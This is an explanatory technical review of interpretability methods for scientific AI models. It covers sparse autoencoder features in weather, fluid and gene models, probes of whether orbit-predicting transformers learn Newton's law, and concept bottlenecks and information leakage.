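∇·v_h + ∂ω/∂p = 0

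Here v_h is the horizontal wind, p is pressure, which serves as the vertical coordinate, and ω is the rate at which the pressure of a moving parcel of air changes as it rises or sinks. The equation means that air flowing together horizontally has to leave vertically. Another check was hydrostatic balance:

∂p/∂z = −ρg

Under hydrostatic balance, pressure falls with height z at a rate set by air density ρ and gravitational acceleration g. Both relations held about as well as in ordinary forecasts, except at the extreme setting. They are only approximate even in ERA5, and hydrostatic balance in particular need not hold exactly near a hurricane's core.

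The check most specific to cyclones was gradient-wind balance, the relation between the pressure slope around a storm and the speed of the wind circling it. For moderate values of γ, the wind speeds calculated from the altered pressure field stayed close to the altered winds, so the edit had changed the pressure along with the wind.

This is good evidence that the direction affects storm intensity in GraphCast, but weaker evidence that the feature itself encodes the balance between wind and pressure. The eight layers after the modified one were trained to produce realistic weather, so they might turn many kinds of disturbance into a balanced storm. MacMillan and Ouellette raise this possibility, which they call self-repair. To help distinguish the two explanations, one could push the same points equally far along a random direction and check whether this also produces a stronger, balanced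 hurricane.

*Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* extends the interventions to seven storms and two other features. Amplifying a feature associated with convection, the rising of warm air, reduced the error in sea-level pressure by 2% to 75%, with a median of 51%. Amplifying a feature associated with spin near the surface reduced it by 15% to 71%, with a median of 42%. These figures use the amplification that worked best for each storm, which a forecaster couldn't know in advance. AI models also tend to forecast cyclones that are too weak, so almost anything that strengthens a storm would reduce the error. The results confirm that the features influence intensity, but they don't yet provide a way to correct forecasts.

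### Retraining the autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random parameters, and different starting parameters may lead it to learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of a language model, changing only the random starting parameters. Only 30% of the features were shared across runs. TopK autoencoders, which most of the scientific studies use, were more sensitive to the starting parameters than an older type.

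To examine what this means for cyclones in GraphCast, Liu and colleagues trained five autoencoders on each of the 16 layers and compared the features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019, using IBTrACS for positions and ERA5 for pressures. For position, they measured how well the points where a feature is active overlap with the area of strong winds. In their main autoencoder for the eighth layer, the best feature had a median overlap score of 0.51. Although this score is also called F1, it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.48 because it uses different storm outlines and no fitted probe. The next three features scored between 0.15 and 0.20.

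To measure how widely the features share an attribute, Liu and colleagues gave each feature a share pᵢ of the total score for that attribute and computed

N = 1 ÷ Σpᵢ²

N is an effective number of features, calculated in the same way as the effective dimensionality of DINOv3's representation of storms. It was about 18 for the storm's position and about 60 for the shape of the pressure field around it, with an overlap equivalent to about four features. The cyclone was therefore represented by many features, rather than by a single one or by one for position and another for pressure.

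For intensity, N was about 700, but this number is hard to interpret because the score credits any feature whose peak strength, on a scale from 0 to 1, is closer to the storm's intensity than zero is. A feature that stayed near the typical intensity for every storm would be credited without tracking intensity. The result therefore suggests that no small group of features specialises in intensity, but not that hundreds of features encode it.

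The same general pattern appeared in all five autoencoders for the eighth layer, although the individual features differed. The leading feature's overlap with cyclones ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. It was well ahead of the second-best feature in one run, but ahead by less than 0.03 in another. The first GraphCast study may therefore have found a single clear cyclone feature partly because of a lucky training run, and intervening on the leading feature from another run might have given a less clear result.

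In the early layers, the leading feature matched a cyclone's present position better than its position six hours later. From the eighth layer on, the leading feature matched the later position better. One would expect this from a model that turns the present state into a six-hour forecast.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer an explanation for why some features change between runs. In language models, they found that stable features contribute most to reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones matter little individually. Unstable features can still span the same plane, or another low-dimensional space, in every run. Only the axes within that space differ, just as u and v are different axes for the same plane as p and w. If this applies to weather models, researchers should probably name and alter small groups of features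 instead of single ones.

### Less stable features in fluid models

Cyclones are a favourable case because they are compact, distinctive and well catalogued. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) studied a harder case in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*. They trained an autoencoder with 22,528 features on a middle layer of Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on simulations of 19 kinds of physical system, from stars to sound waves. They tested the autoencoder on shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and roll up into vortices.

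They ranked the features by how closely they followed enstrophy, which is the square of the fluid's local rate of spin, added up over the whole area:

E = ∫ |ω|² dx

For each time step of a simulation, they added up a feature's strength over all positions and compared the total with the enstrophy, E. The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85. They then shuffled the enstrophy values 100 times and recomputed the correlations to find a threshold that chance should exceed 1% of the time, which was 0.30. About 10% of all features exceeded it, or 6% according to one of the study's figure captions. Either way, too many features passed for correlation with enstrophy to identify a small, meaningful set.

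The threshold is probably too low as well. Enstrophy changes smoothly over a simulation, so anything that drifts steadily with time will correlate with it. Shuffling destroys this smoothness, which makes chance correlations look smaller than they are. The highest of more than 20,000 correlations with one smooth curve was 0.85, which is not strong evidence of a feature for enstrophy.

Maps of the features gave a similar result. Early in two simulations with different viscosities, the same features marked the same bands of fluid. A few dozen time steps later they no longer did, and features that had marked one side of a vortex no longer marked similar vortices. In a third simulation, even the top features showed no clear pattern. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald say that the cause may be their autoencoder or their choice of layer, not Walrus. This test also provided less data for checking the features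 than the GraphCast test did, because enstrophy is a single number per time step, whereas the cyclone labels cover every point on the globe.

They did not alter any features, and it isn't obvious how to do so for flows of this kind. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (Hu, Glatt and Liu, 2026) studies a network that predicts the flow past a cylinder, where vortices break away from alternate sides at a steady rhythm. Such a network can predict the right vortices at slightly the wrong time. Multiplying a feature by a constant, as in the hurricane experiment, either had no effect or made the predictions much worse.

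Representing a rhythm takes two features a quarter of a cycle apart, which behave like cos θ and sin θ as the phase θ advances. Doubling one of them distorts the cycle without moving the flow along it. Rotating the pair by an angle φ gives cos(θ + φ) and sin(θ + φ), which is the same flow slightly later. When Hu and colleagues rotated pairs of autoencoder features in this way, the error relative to a time-shifted target fell by 26.1%. The same procedure reduced it by 16.0% when applied to principal components, the directions of greatest variance, and by 4.1% when applied to the network's own coordinates. The autoencoder's features therefore worked best of the three, but only for an edit designed around the physics of the flow. A failed edit to a single feature doesn't show that the feature is physically meaningless.

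### Gene databases and gene perturbations

Biologists have a different kind of catalogue, which lists the genes involved in each cellular process. They can also intervene on real cells by reducing the activity of a chosen gene. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) uses both to examine Geneformer and scGPT, two models each trained on the gene activity of about 30 million single cells.

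Kendiukhov trained autoencoders on every layer of both models, which produced 82,525 working features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. Kendiukhov then tested whether the 20 genes that activate each feature most strongly share an entry in any of five databases more often than chance would explain. They did for 52.4% of the features in Geneformer and 31.0% in scGPT. One Geneformer feature, for example, responds most to genes that drive cell division, and another to genes that copy and repair DNA.

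Some of these features also affect Geneformer's output more strongly for the expected genes. Kendiukhov switched off 50 well-annotated features one at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. For the median feature, the change was 2.36 times as large for genes in the matching database entry as for other genes. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, which shows no such effect, but that test is weak evidence about the model because it used the same placeholder value for every gene's activity.

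The harder test used data from an experiment in which other researchers had reduced the activity of single genes in a line of leukaemia cells. Kendiukhov selected 100 of these genes, 48 of which produce transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. If Geneformer represents this control, reducing a transcription factor should change features linked to the genes it controls. Of the 100 perturbations, 92 changed at least one feature, but the changed features matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors. If each test had a 5% chance of a false match, chance alone would produce about two or three matches.

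Leukaemia cells might be too uniform to reveal the connections, so Kendiukhov trained new autoencoders on a mixture of these cells and cells from the immune system, kidney and lung. The best layer now gave 5 matches out of 48, but none of the original three was among them, which again looks like chance.

The two results differ because a model can match a catalogue of related genes without learning the mechanism that relates them. Suppose gene A switches on genes B and C. In ordinary cells, the expression of all three rises and falls together, and a database lists them under the same process. A model that has learned only which genes go together can have a feature that matches this entry perfectly. Reducing A's expression also lowers that of B and C, whereas reducing B's leaves A and C unchanged. A model that matches the mechanism must predict both results, but one that has learned only that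 the three genes go together has no basis for predicting different results, because it hasn't learned which gene controls the others.

For cyclones, the hurricane experiment went beyond matching a catalogue, because it changed the feature and looked at what wind and pressure did together.

Evidence from protein models so far consists mostly of catalogues of features. Elana Simon and James Zou reported in 2025 that autoencoder features from a language model of protein sequences match known binding sites, structural motifs and functional regions much more often than the model's single coordinates do. These matches are useful for annotating proteins, but by themselves they don't show that the model captures the forces that cause binding. The co-folding models failed in this respect when researchers altered the binding site.

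### Partly random autoencoders

All these studies assume that a trained dictionary contains directions the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

They first made artificial representations from 3,200 known directions in 100 coordinates, with about 20 directions active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder tested explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were common ones. This is a particular concern in high-risk science, where the rare directions may represent dangerous events. GraphCast's cyclone feature shows that autoencoders can find something that occurs at one point in 10,000, but nobody knows how many equally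 rare features they miss.

Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary autoencoders, trained on real language models, with versions whose training they had restricted. In one version, they fixed the dictionary at random directions and trained only the encoder. In another, they kept the encoder's weights random. In a third, each dictionary direction could move during training but had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

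To score interpretability, one language model described each feature from the texts that activate it. Another then used the description to predict which new texts would activate the feature. Guessing would score 0.5. Trained autoencoders scored 0.90, and partly random ones scored 0.87. The table gives other scores for one type of autoencoder on one layer of the language model Gemma 2.

| Version | Variance explained | Recognising a concept from one feature | Editing one fact without changing others |
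|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

An autoencoder can score well on these tests without having found the variables the model uses, because almost any concept will match some of its tens of thousands of features.

The comparison is weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than it appears from the closest pairs of numbers. No single partly random version matched the trained one on everything, and many of the small gaps were statistically significant. The version that came closest on editing was also not very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 coordinates typically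 have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 leaves ample room for learning. When the directions could not move at all, the editing score fell from 0.72 to 0.55. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of the method.

A different baseline keeps the autoencoder and randomises the network it is applied to. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that autoencoders trained on language models with random parameters often scored about as well on interpretability as those trained on real ones. The average score did not reflect a difference in the features. In random networks, they mostly responded to one or a few particular words, while in trained networks they became less tied to single words in the deeper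 layers. Similarly, the untrained GraphCast showed daily and yearly cycles like those of the trained model but had fewer features that resembled weather.

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the random dictionary to Earth science. They studied AlphaEarth, a model that summarises a year of satellite images as 64 numbers, or coordinates, for every ten-metre square of land. They compared these coordinates and the features of a trained sparse autoencoder with published land-cover maps, grouped into 20 concepts such as water and cropland. A typical coordinate was associated with 12 of the 20 concepts, whereas 88% of the autoencoder's features were associated with at most one, so the features appear much easier to interpret.

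But a random dictionary scored 89%, so the apparent clarity came from sparsity. Each feature is active on only 1% or 2% of the land and can hardly be associated with many broad concepts. Most were associated with none. Training did improve the reconstruction of AlphaEarth's numbers. With 16 active features, the trained dictionary left 2.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 22% for the random one.

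### Which scientific findings this threatens

This criticism applies most to results that rest on finding matches among many features. The clearest case is Walrus's feature for enstrophy, which was the best of 22,528 on a lenient test. A random dictionary of the same size might well contain one as good. The criticism also applies to the sea-ice features, because many features have a yearly cycle even in an untrained network.

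The share of gene features that match databases is also in doubt. Kendiukhov compared the features with the 50 directions of greatest variance in each layer of Geneformer. Features close to those directions matched a database much less often, 14% of the time. That comparison doesn't show how often features from a random dictionary would match. Genes in the same process are active together in the data, so even a random dictionary with a trained encoder could group many of them. The share of matches was highest, at 58.6%, in Geneformer's first layer, where the model has done the least processing.

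The evidence for the cyclone feature is stronger because it comes from outside the autoencoder. Two research groups compared features with different records of cyclone positions, and the second group found the same overall pattern in repeated training runs. So GraphCast's activations do contain cyclone positions, and a few directions are enough to identify them. Neither group reports comparing the trained dictionary with a random one, so it is unknown whether the trained one is much better at this.

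In the hurricane experiment, adding a certain vector at GraphCast's eighth layer makes Ida stronger, and wind and pressure change together as they should. This result holds regardless of how the vector was found. But the editing scores are a reason not to conclude that the vector is GraphCast's own variable for cyclone strength, since many directions that partly overlap with the relevant ones might produce the same effect.

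The result for transcription factors also rests on outside data, from real cells, and doesn't depend on a score that could make the features look better than they are. But a poor dictionary can leave out knowledge the model has, as well as suggest knowledge it lacks. If Geneformer represents a transcription factor's targets along directions that the autoencoder missed, the test would still come out negative. It could also miss real matches because databases list only some of the true targets, and because perturbations changed only two or three features on average. The result of 3 out of 48 is therefore evidence against the claim that these features reveal how genes control one another, and somewhat weaker evidence against Geneformer itself. Comparing Geneformer's predictions of the effects of new perturbations with data from real cells would test the model without relying on a dictionary.

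## Testing whether a model uses the physics on new tasks

Strengthening a cyclone feature inside GraphCast tests whether the model uses that feature in its ordinary forecasts. But scientists often adapt a trained model to a new task with only a few labelled examples, and the model may represent a quantity without using it for the new task. An astronomer who knows the law of gravity and the force on a planet at one point of its orbit can calculate the force at every other point. A network that represents the planet's distance from its star could use that distance to do the same, but after training on a few such points, it might instead follow another pattern that happens to fit them.

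A model encodes a quantity if a probe can read it from the representation, and relies on the quantity if its outputs depend on it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) separated the two in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, using a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. They gave a planner the true positions and velocities as its internal state, then added noise to the rule that predicts the next state. A linear probe still recovered the state with an R² of 1, but the planner got worse at the task.

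Good performance doesn't prove that internal predictions are accurate either. TD-MPC2, an agent that learns to control such systems, performed well on the cart and a pendulum when given images. Its performance fell sharply when Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts trained to choose rewarding actions and planned with its internal predictions alone.

### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model relies on the physics by examining how the model generalises from a few examples. The paper calls this method an inductive bias probe, although it does not involve inspecting the model's representation. The researcher first uses domain knowledge to define a state φ(x), which contains everything about an input x that should matter. For a planet, this might be its position, velocity and mass.

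The researcher then generates many small artificial datasets in which the label depends only on the state. For each dataset D, they fine-tune a fresh copy of the model, which means continuing its training on the new examples, and record its predictions m_D(x) on other inputs. If the model relies on the state, it should treat inputs in the same state alike and inputs in different states differently. When there are finitely many states and the labels are 0 or 1, two scores measure this:

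R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

Each probability is an average over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB measures how often the model makes the same prediction for inputs that share a state, and D-IB measures how often it makes different predictions for inputs in different states.

Suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a strip with two positions, and each input is a pair of moves. The state is the counter's final position.

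| Input | Moves | Final position |
|---|---|---|
| A | right, left | 1 |
| B | stay, stay | 1 |
| C | right, stay | 2 |
| D | stay, right | 2 |

A coin toss decides each position's label, so the four possible labellings (00, 01, 10 and 11) are equally likely. The model learns the labels of A and D and then predicts all four.

A learner that relies on position gives B the same label as A, and C the same label as D. Inputs at the same position always get the same label, so R-IB is 1. Inputs at different positions get the same label whenever the two coin tosses match, which happens half the time, so D-IB is 0.5.

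Another learner might use only the first move. It gives A and C the same label, because both start with "right", and it gives B and D the same label. A and B then agree only when the tosses match, as do C and D, so R-IB is 0.5. Among pairs at different positions, A and C always agree, B and D always agree, and the other two pairs agree half the time. Average agreement is 0.75, so D-IB is 0.25.

| Learner | R-IB | D-IB |
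|---|---|---|
| Relies on position | 1 | 0.5 |
| Looks at the first move | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Gives every input the same label | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither score is enough alone, because a model that always gives the same answer gets a perfect R-IB score, and random guessing matches the ideal learner on D-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is ideal and 0 is uninformative.

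On a strip with five positions, all five types of network tested always predicted a legal next move. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, still scored only 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB. In Othello, it scored 0.70 and 0.62, although 99.9% of its top predictions were legal moves. It was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves, which makes sense for a network trained only to predict moves.

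However, the Othello scores miss something useful that the network evidently learned about the board from training on games. By these measures, training had not helped at all, since a transformer with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both networks to predict which colour held more squares, the one trained on games was 96% accurate and the other 75%.

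### A transformer trained on orbits

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and recorded the positions of the star and planets at intervals of a week or six months. The data came to 20 billion tokens, the units that a transformer processes in sequence. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each position from the earlier ones. Its R² on new solar systems was above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was roughly a thousandth of that of a baseline that repeats the last known position.

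The inductive bias probe involved fine-tuning the transformer on 100 small datasets, whose labels were weighted sums of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and comparing it with a simple model that received these quantities directly. The transformer often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

They then tried a quantity that physicists care about. Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at distance r as

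F = G m₁m₂/r²

where G is a constant. They fine-tuned the transformer on the eight planets of our solar system, using the true force vectors at 1% of the recorded positions. Its predictions for the other positions were poor. A much simpler learner, which received the true state and averaged the forces at the two most similar labelled states, predicted them well.

To find out what rule the transformer was following, they fine-tuned it again on thousands of solar systems to predict only the size of the force, and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that reproduces a set of numbers. The program tries many combinations of permitted operations, here addition, multiplication, inverses, sines, cosines and exponentials, and keeps changing the ones that fit best. It favours short formulas, because a long enough one can fit anything. From five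 random samples of predictions, it returned these formulas, each up to a constant factor:

| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. The second can't vary by a factor of two, because cos(cos(x)) always lies between 0.54 and 1. The orbits in the data range from 0.3 to 42 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and the true force on a planet falls by a factor of almost 20,000 over that range. The same program recovered Newton's law in all five samples when Vafa and colleagues applied it to the predictions of the learner with the true state.

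They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. A safer conclusion is that its predictions follow no simple law. All five samples came from one fine-tuned model, which computes a single fixed function, and the program must return a formula even when no short one fits.

The learner with the true state also had an advantage. Light and heavy planets follow the same orbits around a much heavier star, so positions alone don't reveal a planet's mass, on which the force depends. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from every test system in the training data, which is enough to determine the combined effect of the masses. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal the masses. This transformer did no better on the inductive bias probe, and symbolic regression gave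 m₁/exp(r), which falls with distance but is not the correct law.

### Kepler's variables and Newton's

Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The ellipse's half-length a, half-width b and orientation stay the same throughout the orbit. The gravitational force on the planet changes from moment to moment, but Newton's law explains why orbits are ellipses and also applies to tides and falling objects.

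Kepler's description is less general, but it isn't a shortcut like the link between asthma and survival in the pneumonia data. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, counts a pattern as real if a finite description of it compresses the data and supports reliable predictions, as the ellipse easily does.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied cyclones in GraphCast, investigated why the transformer had not found the force. They began with its inputs. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of 768 numbers, initially random. The network therefore has to learn that neighbouring bins are close together in space. A linear probe that Liu and colleagues fitted to the trained model's lists recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86.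 In their smaller experiments, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

They call the poor map a deal-breaker, because a network can't compute a force from a distance it doesn't have. This is plausible but unproven, because the probe examined only the first step of the network and later layers might repair the map. Those layers must repair it to some extent, since the final position predictions are extremely accurate.

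Entering the coordinates as continuous numbers removes the need to learn a map. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to small errors that build up as the network predicts from its own predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. They added random noise to the input positions during training to make the network less sensitive to such errors. With the best noise level, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every amount of data they tried.

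The network still represented the ellipse better than the force, until they also shortened its context, the number of past positions it can use. Newton's law needs only two. If **r** is the planet's position relative to the sun, M the sun's mass and Δt a short time step, then

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) − GM **r**(t)/|**r**(t)|³ × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends the path towards the sun. For example, with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, a planet on a circular orbit can move from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in one step. A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199) next. The force term subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), the correct next position to three decimal places. A network given 100 past positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

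Liu and colleagues used linear probes to find out which variables each network represented:

| Context | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |

The longer context probably gives better forecasts because a fit to 100 points averages out errors in individual positions. A developer who chose the context length by forecast accuracy would therefore get a network that uses Kepler's variables and represents the deeper law less precisely than the shorter-context network does, without having deliberately chosen between the two.

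The "Keplerian" and "Newtonian" networks differ less than their labels suggest. All the simulated orbits have GM = 1, so two positions determine both the force and, to a good approximation, the whole ellipse. Each network could therefore compute either set of variables. The networks differ in which set they represent almost perfectly, but a linear probe recovers most of the other set from each.

The fixed mass also limits what we can infer from the experiment about the original transformer. The stars in the earlier study had different masses, and it takes at least three positions to determine how strongly a star bends a planet's path, so a context of two positions would not be enough to predict those orbits.

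Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes and did not repeat the adaptation test. Their results show that the short-context network encodes force very accurately, but not that it would use force when learning a new task. They speculate that a network with Newton's variables would perform better in situations unlike its training data, which is the main practical reason to prefer one, but they did not test this. They also did not alter the encoded force to see whether the predicted path bends accordingly. Such causal tests are possible for simple physical systems. IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, describes a study that used both correlational and causal criteria to identify the numerical method inside transformers trained on oscillators.

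### Fine-tuning can change what it measures

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to the adaptation test itself. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, but froze its parameters and fitted a linear probe for force. On 50 test sets outside the training conditions, the probe's predictions correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw inputs. After they fine-tuned the whole network to predict force, the correlation was 0.05.

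They blame the narrow data used for fine-tuning, in which every star had the same mass. The parts of the network that changed most became less correlated with the planet's speed and distance, while their correlation with mass stayed the same. They think the fine-tuning erased knowledge the model had. This explanation fits the solar system test, which has only one star, but it fits the symbolic regression less well, because Vafa and colleagues describe using stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses there.

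The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. If a probe can recover force from a model, but the model predicts force badly after fine-tuning, then the model encodes force without using it in the new task. Internò and colleagues add that whether a model uses force depends on how it is adapted as well as on the model itself. When they fine-tuned only the last layer, the correlation was 0.65. A scientist who needs forces from such a model would do better to freeze it and fit a linear map, and one who plans to fine-tune the whole model should test it afterwards.

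Fine-tuning can also make a model seem to have learned more physics in its original training than it did. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had been trained to simulate a supernova but did so poorly. Linear probes for the energy of the gas had correlations of about 0.2 at most, but fine-tuning a whole network raised the correlation to 0.71. The network had learned the energy from the new labels, so the higher correlation is little evidence of what it had represented before.

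The evidence that the frozen orbit model contains Newton's law is weaker than a correlation of 0.91 suggests. Internò and colleagues did not compare the model with an untrained network, and a later study by Kutluozen and colleagues showed that wide random networks can pass linear probes almost perfectly. Symbolic regression on the frozen probe's predictions gave several candidate formulas. The best contains the term 0.1/r² but adds a sine expression. Another is 1/(1/r + 1.16), in which gravity gets stronger with distance.

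### Changing the design and repeating the test

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) changed the design of the transformer and tested how well each version adapted. They trained versions with about 109 million parameters on 100,000 simulated orbits, then fine-tuned each one separately on every test orbit, using 25 known forces, and scored its predictions at 424 other positions. The score is the average cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force, which is 1 if every prediction points in the right direction and 0 if every prediction is perpendicular to the true force.

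The plain version scored 0.337, and the best of nine versions scored 0.544. The best version used positions relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its representation of a planet changes as the planet moves. Without further fine-tuning, it still scored higher than the plain version on more elongated orbits (0.508 against 0.308) and with a star twice as heavy (0.413 against 0.271).

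Design therefore seems to affect what a model can learn from a few forces, as one would expect from the work on context length, though each version was trained only once. Even the best result is far from Newton's law. A model would score 0.544 if every prediction were off by 57 degrees, yet the correct direction is from the planet to the star, and the model is given both positions.

Again, another version forecast better than the one that adapted best to forces. It computes each body's next movement partly from its distance to the others and their relative motion, and it had less than half the squared error when predicting positions 128 steps ahead.

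## Building physical meaning into the representation

Christou and colleagues changed the design of an orbit transformer without assigning a quantity to any of its internal numbers. A developer can also decide in advance which internal number will hold which quantity, and train the network to match. The training then also needs measured labels, known equations, or an assumption about what physical variables look like.

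People who build autonomous machines have a practical reason to want physically meaningful representations. A world model is a network that predicts what a machine's sensors will record next. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, argue that the representations in such models have no direct mapping to physical quantities, which limits their use in planning, control and safety verification. Safety rules for a car refer to positions and speeds. If one coordinate of the representation holds the position and another the speed, a monitor can check the predicted states against a rule and brake before the car violates it. Predicted images are a poor substitute because similar images can come from very different states, as Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024) point out in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation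 Learning*. For example, a single frame can look the same whether the car is moving at 10 or 20 metres per second.

### Labels for chosen coordinates

The most direct method needs a measured value of each quantity for every training example. *Applying generative neural networks for fast simulations of the ALICE (CERN) experiment* (2024) describes a supervised autoencoder, which minimises

‖D(E(x)) − x‖² + β‖E(x) − c‖²

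Here E is the encoder, D the decoder that rebuilds the input x, c the list of known variables, and β a weight. The second term pulls each coordinate towards its label. The "directional" autoencoder in *AutoSciLab* (2024) applies a looser constraint, encouraging some directions to correlate with attributes that experts consider relevant and leaving the others free.

A physical model can also replace labels. *Rapid Spectral Parameter Prediction for Black Hole X-Ray Binaries using Physicalised Autoencoders* (2023) uses latent variables as the parameters of such a model. A latent variable used as the temperature then has to affect the output the way temperature does in the model. The method works only as well as the physical model does, and it can't separate two parameters that have the same effect on the output.

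Concept bottlenecks apply the idea to classification. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues trained networks to grade arthritis from knee X-rays in two steps. One part of the network, g, predicts concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint. Another part, f, predicts the grade from those concepts alone. When both parts train together, the objective is

L_task(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

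where y is the grade, cⱼ the radiologist's label for concept j, and λ sets how much the concepts count. A doctor who disagrees with a predicted concept can correct it and see how the grade changes.

### Leakage

All of these objectives reward a coordinate for being close to its label, but they don't prevent it from carrying other information. Suppose a coordinate should equal a storm's central pressure, recorded in whole hectopascals, and the decoder also has to draw the storm's eye. The encoder can output 950.3 for a 950 hPa storm with a visible eye and 949.7 for one without. The error is only 0.3 hPa, so a probe for pressure would score almost perfectly, but the decoder can use the digit after the decimal point to determine whether to draw an eye.

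*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two forms of leakage. In inter-concept leakage, the coordinate for one concept contains information about another beyond what the true labels share. In task leakage, it contains extra information about the final answer:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I is mutual information, C the true concept, Ĉ the network's version of it and Y the answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists two proposed causes. The bottleneck may be too small for what the task needs, or the concepts may be entangled with one another.

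Leakage undermines expert correction, the main use of a bottleneck. If a value of 0.83 for "bone spur" also encodes how narrow the joint is, a doctor who correctly changes it to 1 deletes that information. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that correcting concepts in a leaky model can lower its accuracy. The paper measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts alone. If the true concepts allow 90% and the model reaches 94%, at least four points must come from other information. A model that reaches only 85% may also leak, but this measure would not show it.

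*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a more sensitive test, retraining the model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. The shuffled labels contain no information about an image or its class, so a model that relies on the concepts' meaning should do no better than chance, which is 10% for ten classes. One existing type of model leaked strongly because its final layer could infer the class from continuous concept values. The paper's proposed model showed no leakage.

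A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more information about the answer predicted concepts carry than true ones do. The score was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck, 0.108 for a probabilistic one and 0.002 for an energy-based one. The energy-based model predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so information about the answer doesn't need to leak into the concepts. Before relying on such a score, one should check that changing a concept changes the answer.

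A hard bottleneck, described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), rounds every concept to 0 or 1 so that the decimal places can't carry extra information. This suits a yes-or-no concept, such as the presence of a bone spur, better than a pressure, which has no natural coarse rounding. Rounding also removes information that the task may need when the list of concepts is incomplete. The alternative is to add unlabelled coordinates for whatever the concepts leave out, but the model can then base its answer on those coordinates instead of the concepts.

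### Weak labels and partly known equations

Outside a laboratory, labels are usually approximate. A GPS receiver, for example, gives a position to within a few metres. Mao and colleagues designed their Physically Interpretable World Model (PIWM) to learn from approximate labels like these, given as ranges, and from equations of motion whose form is known but whose constants, such as masses and friction, are not.

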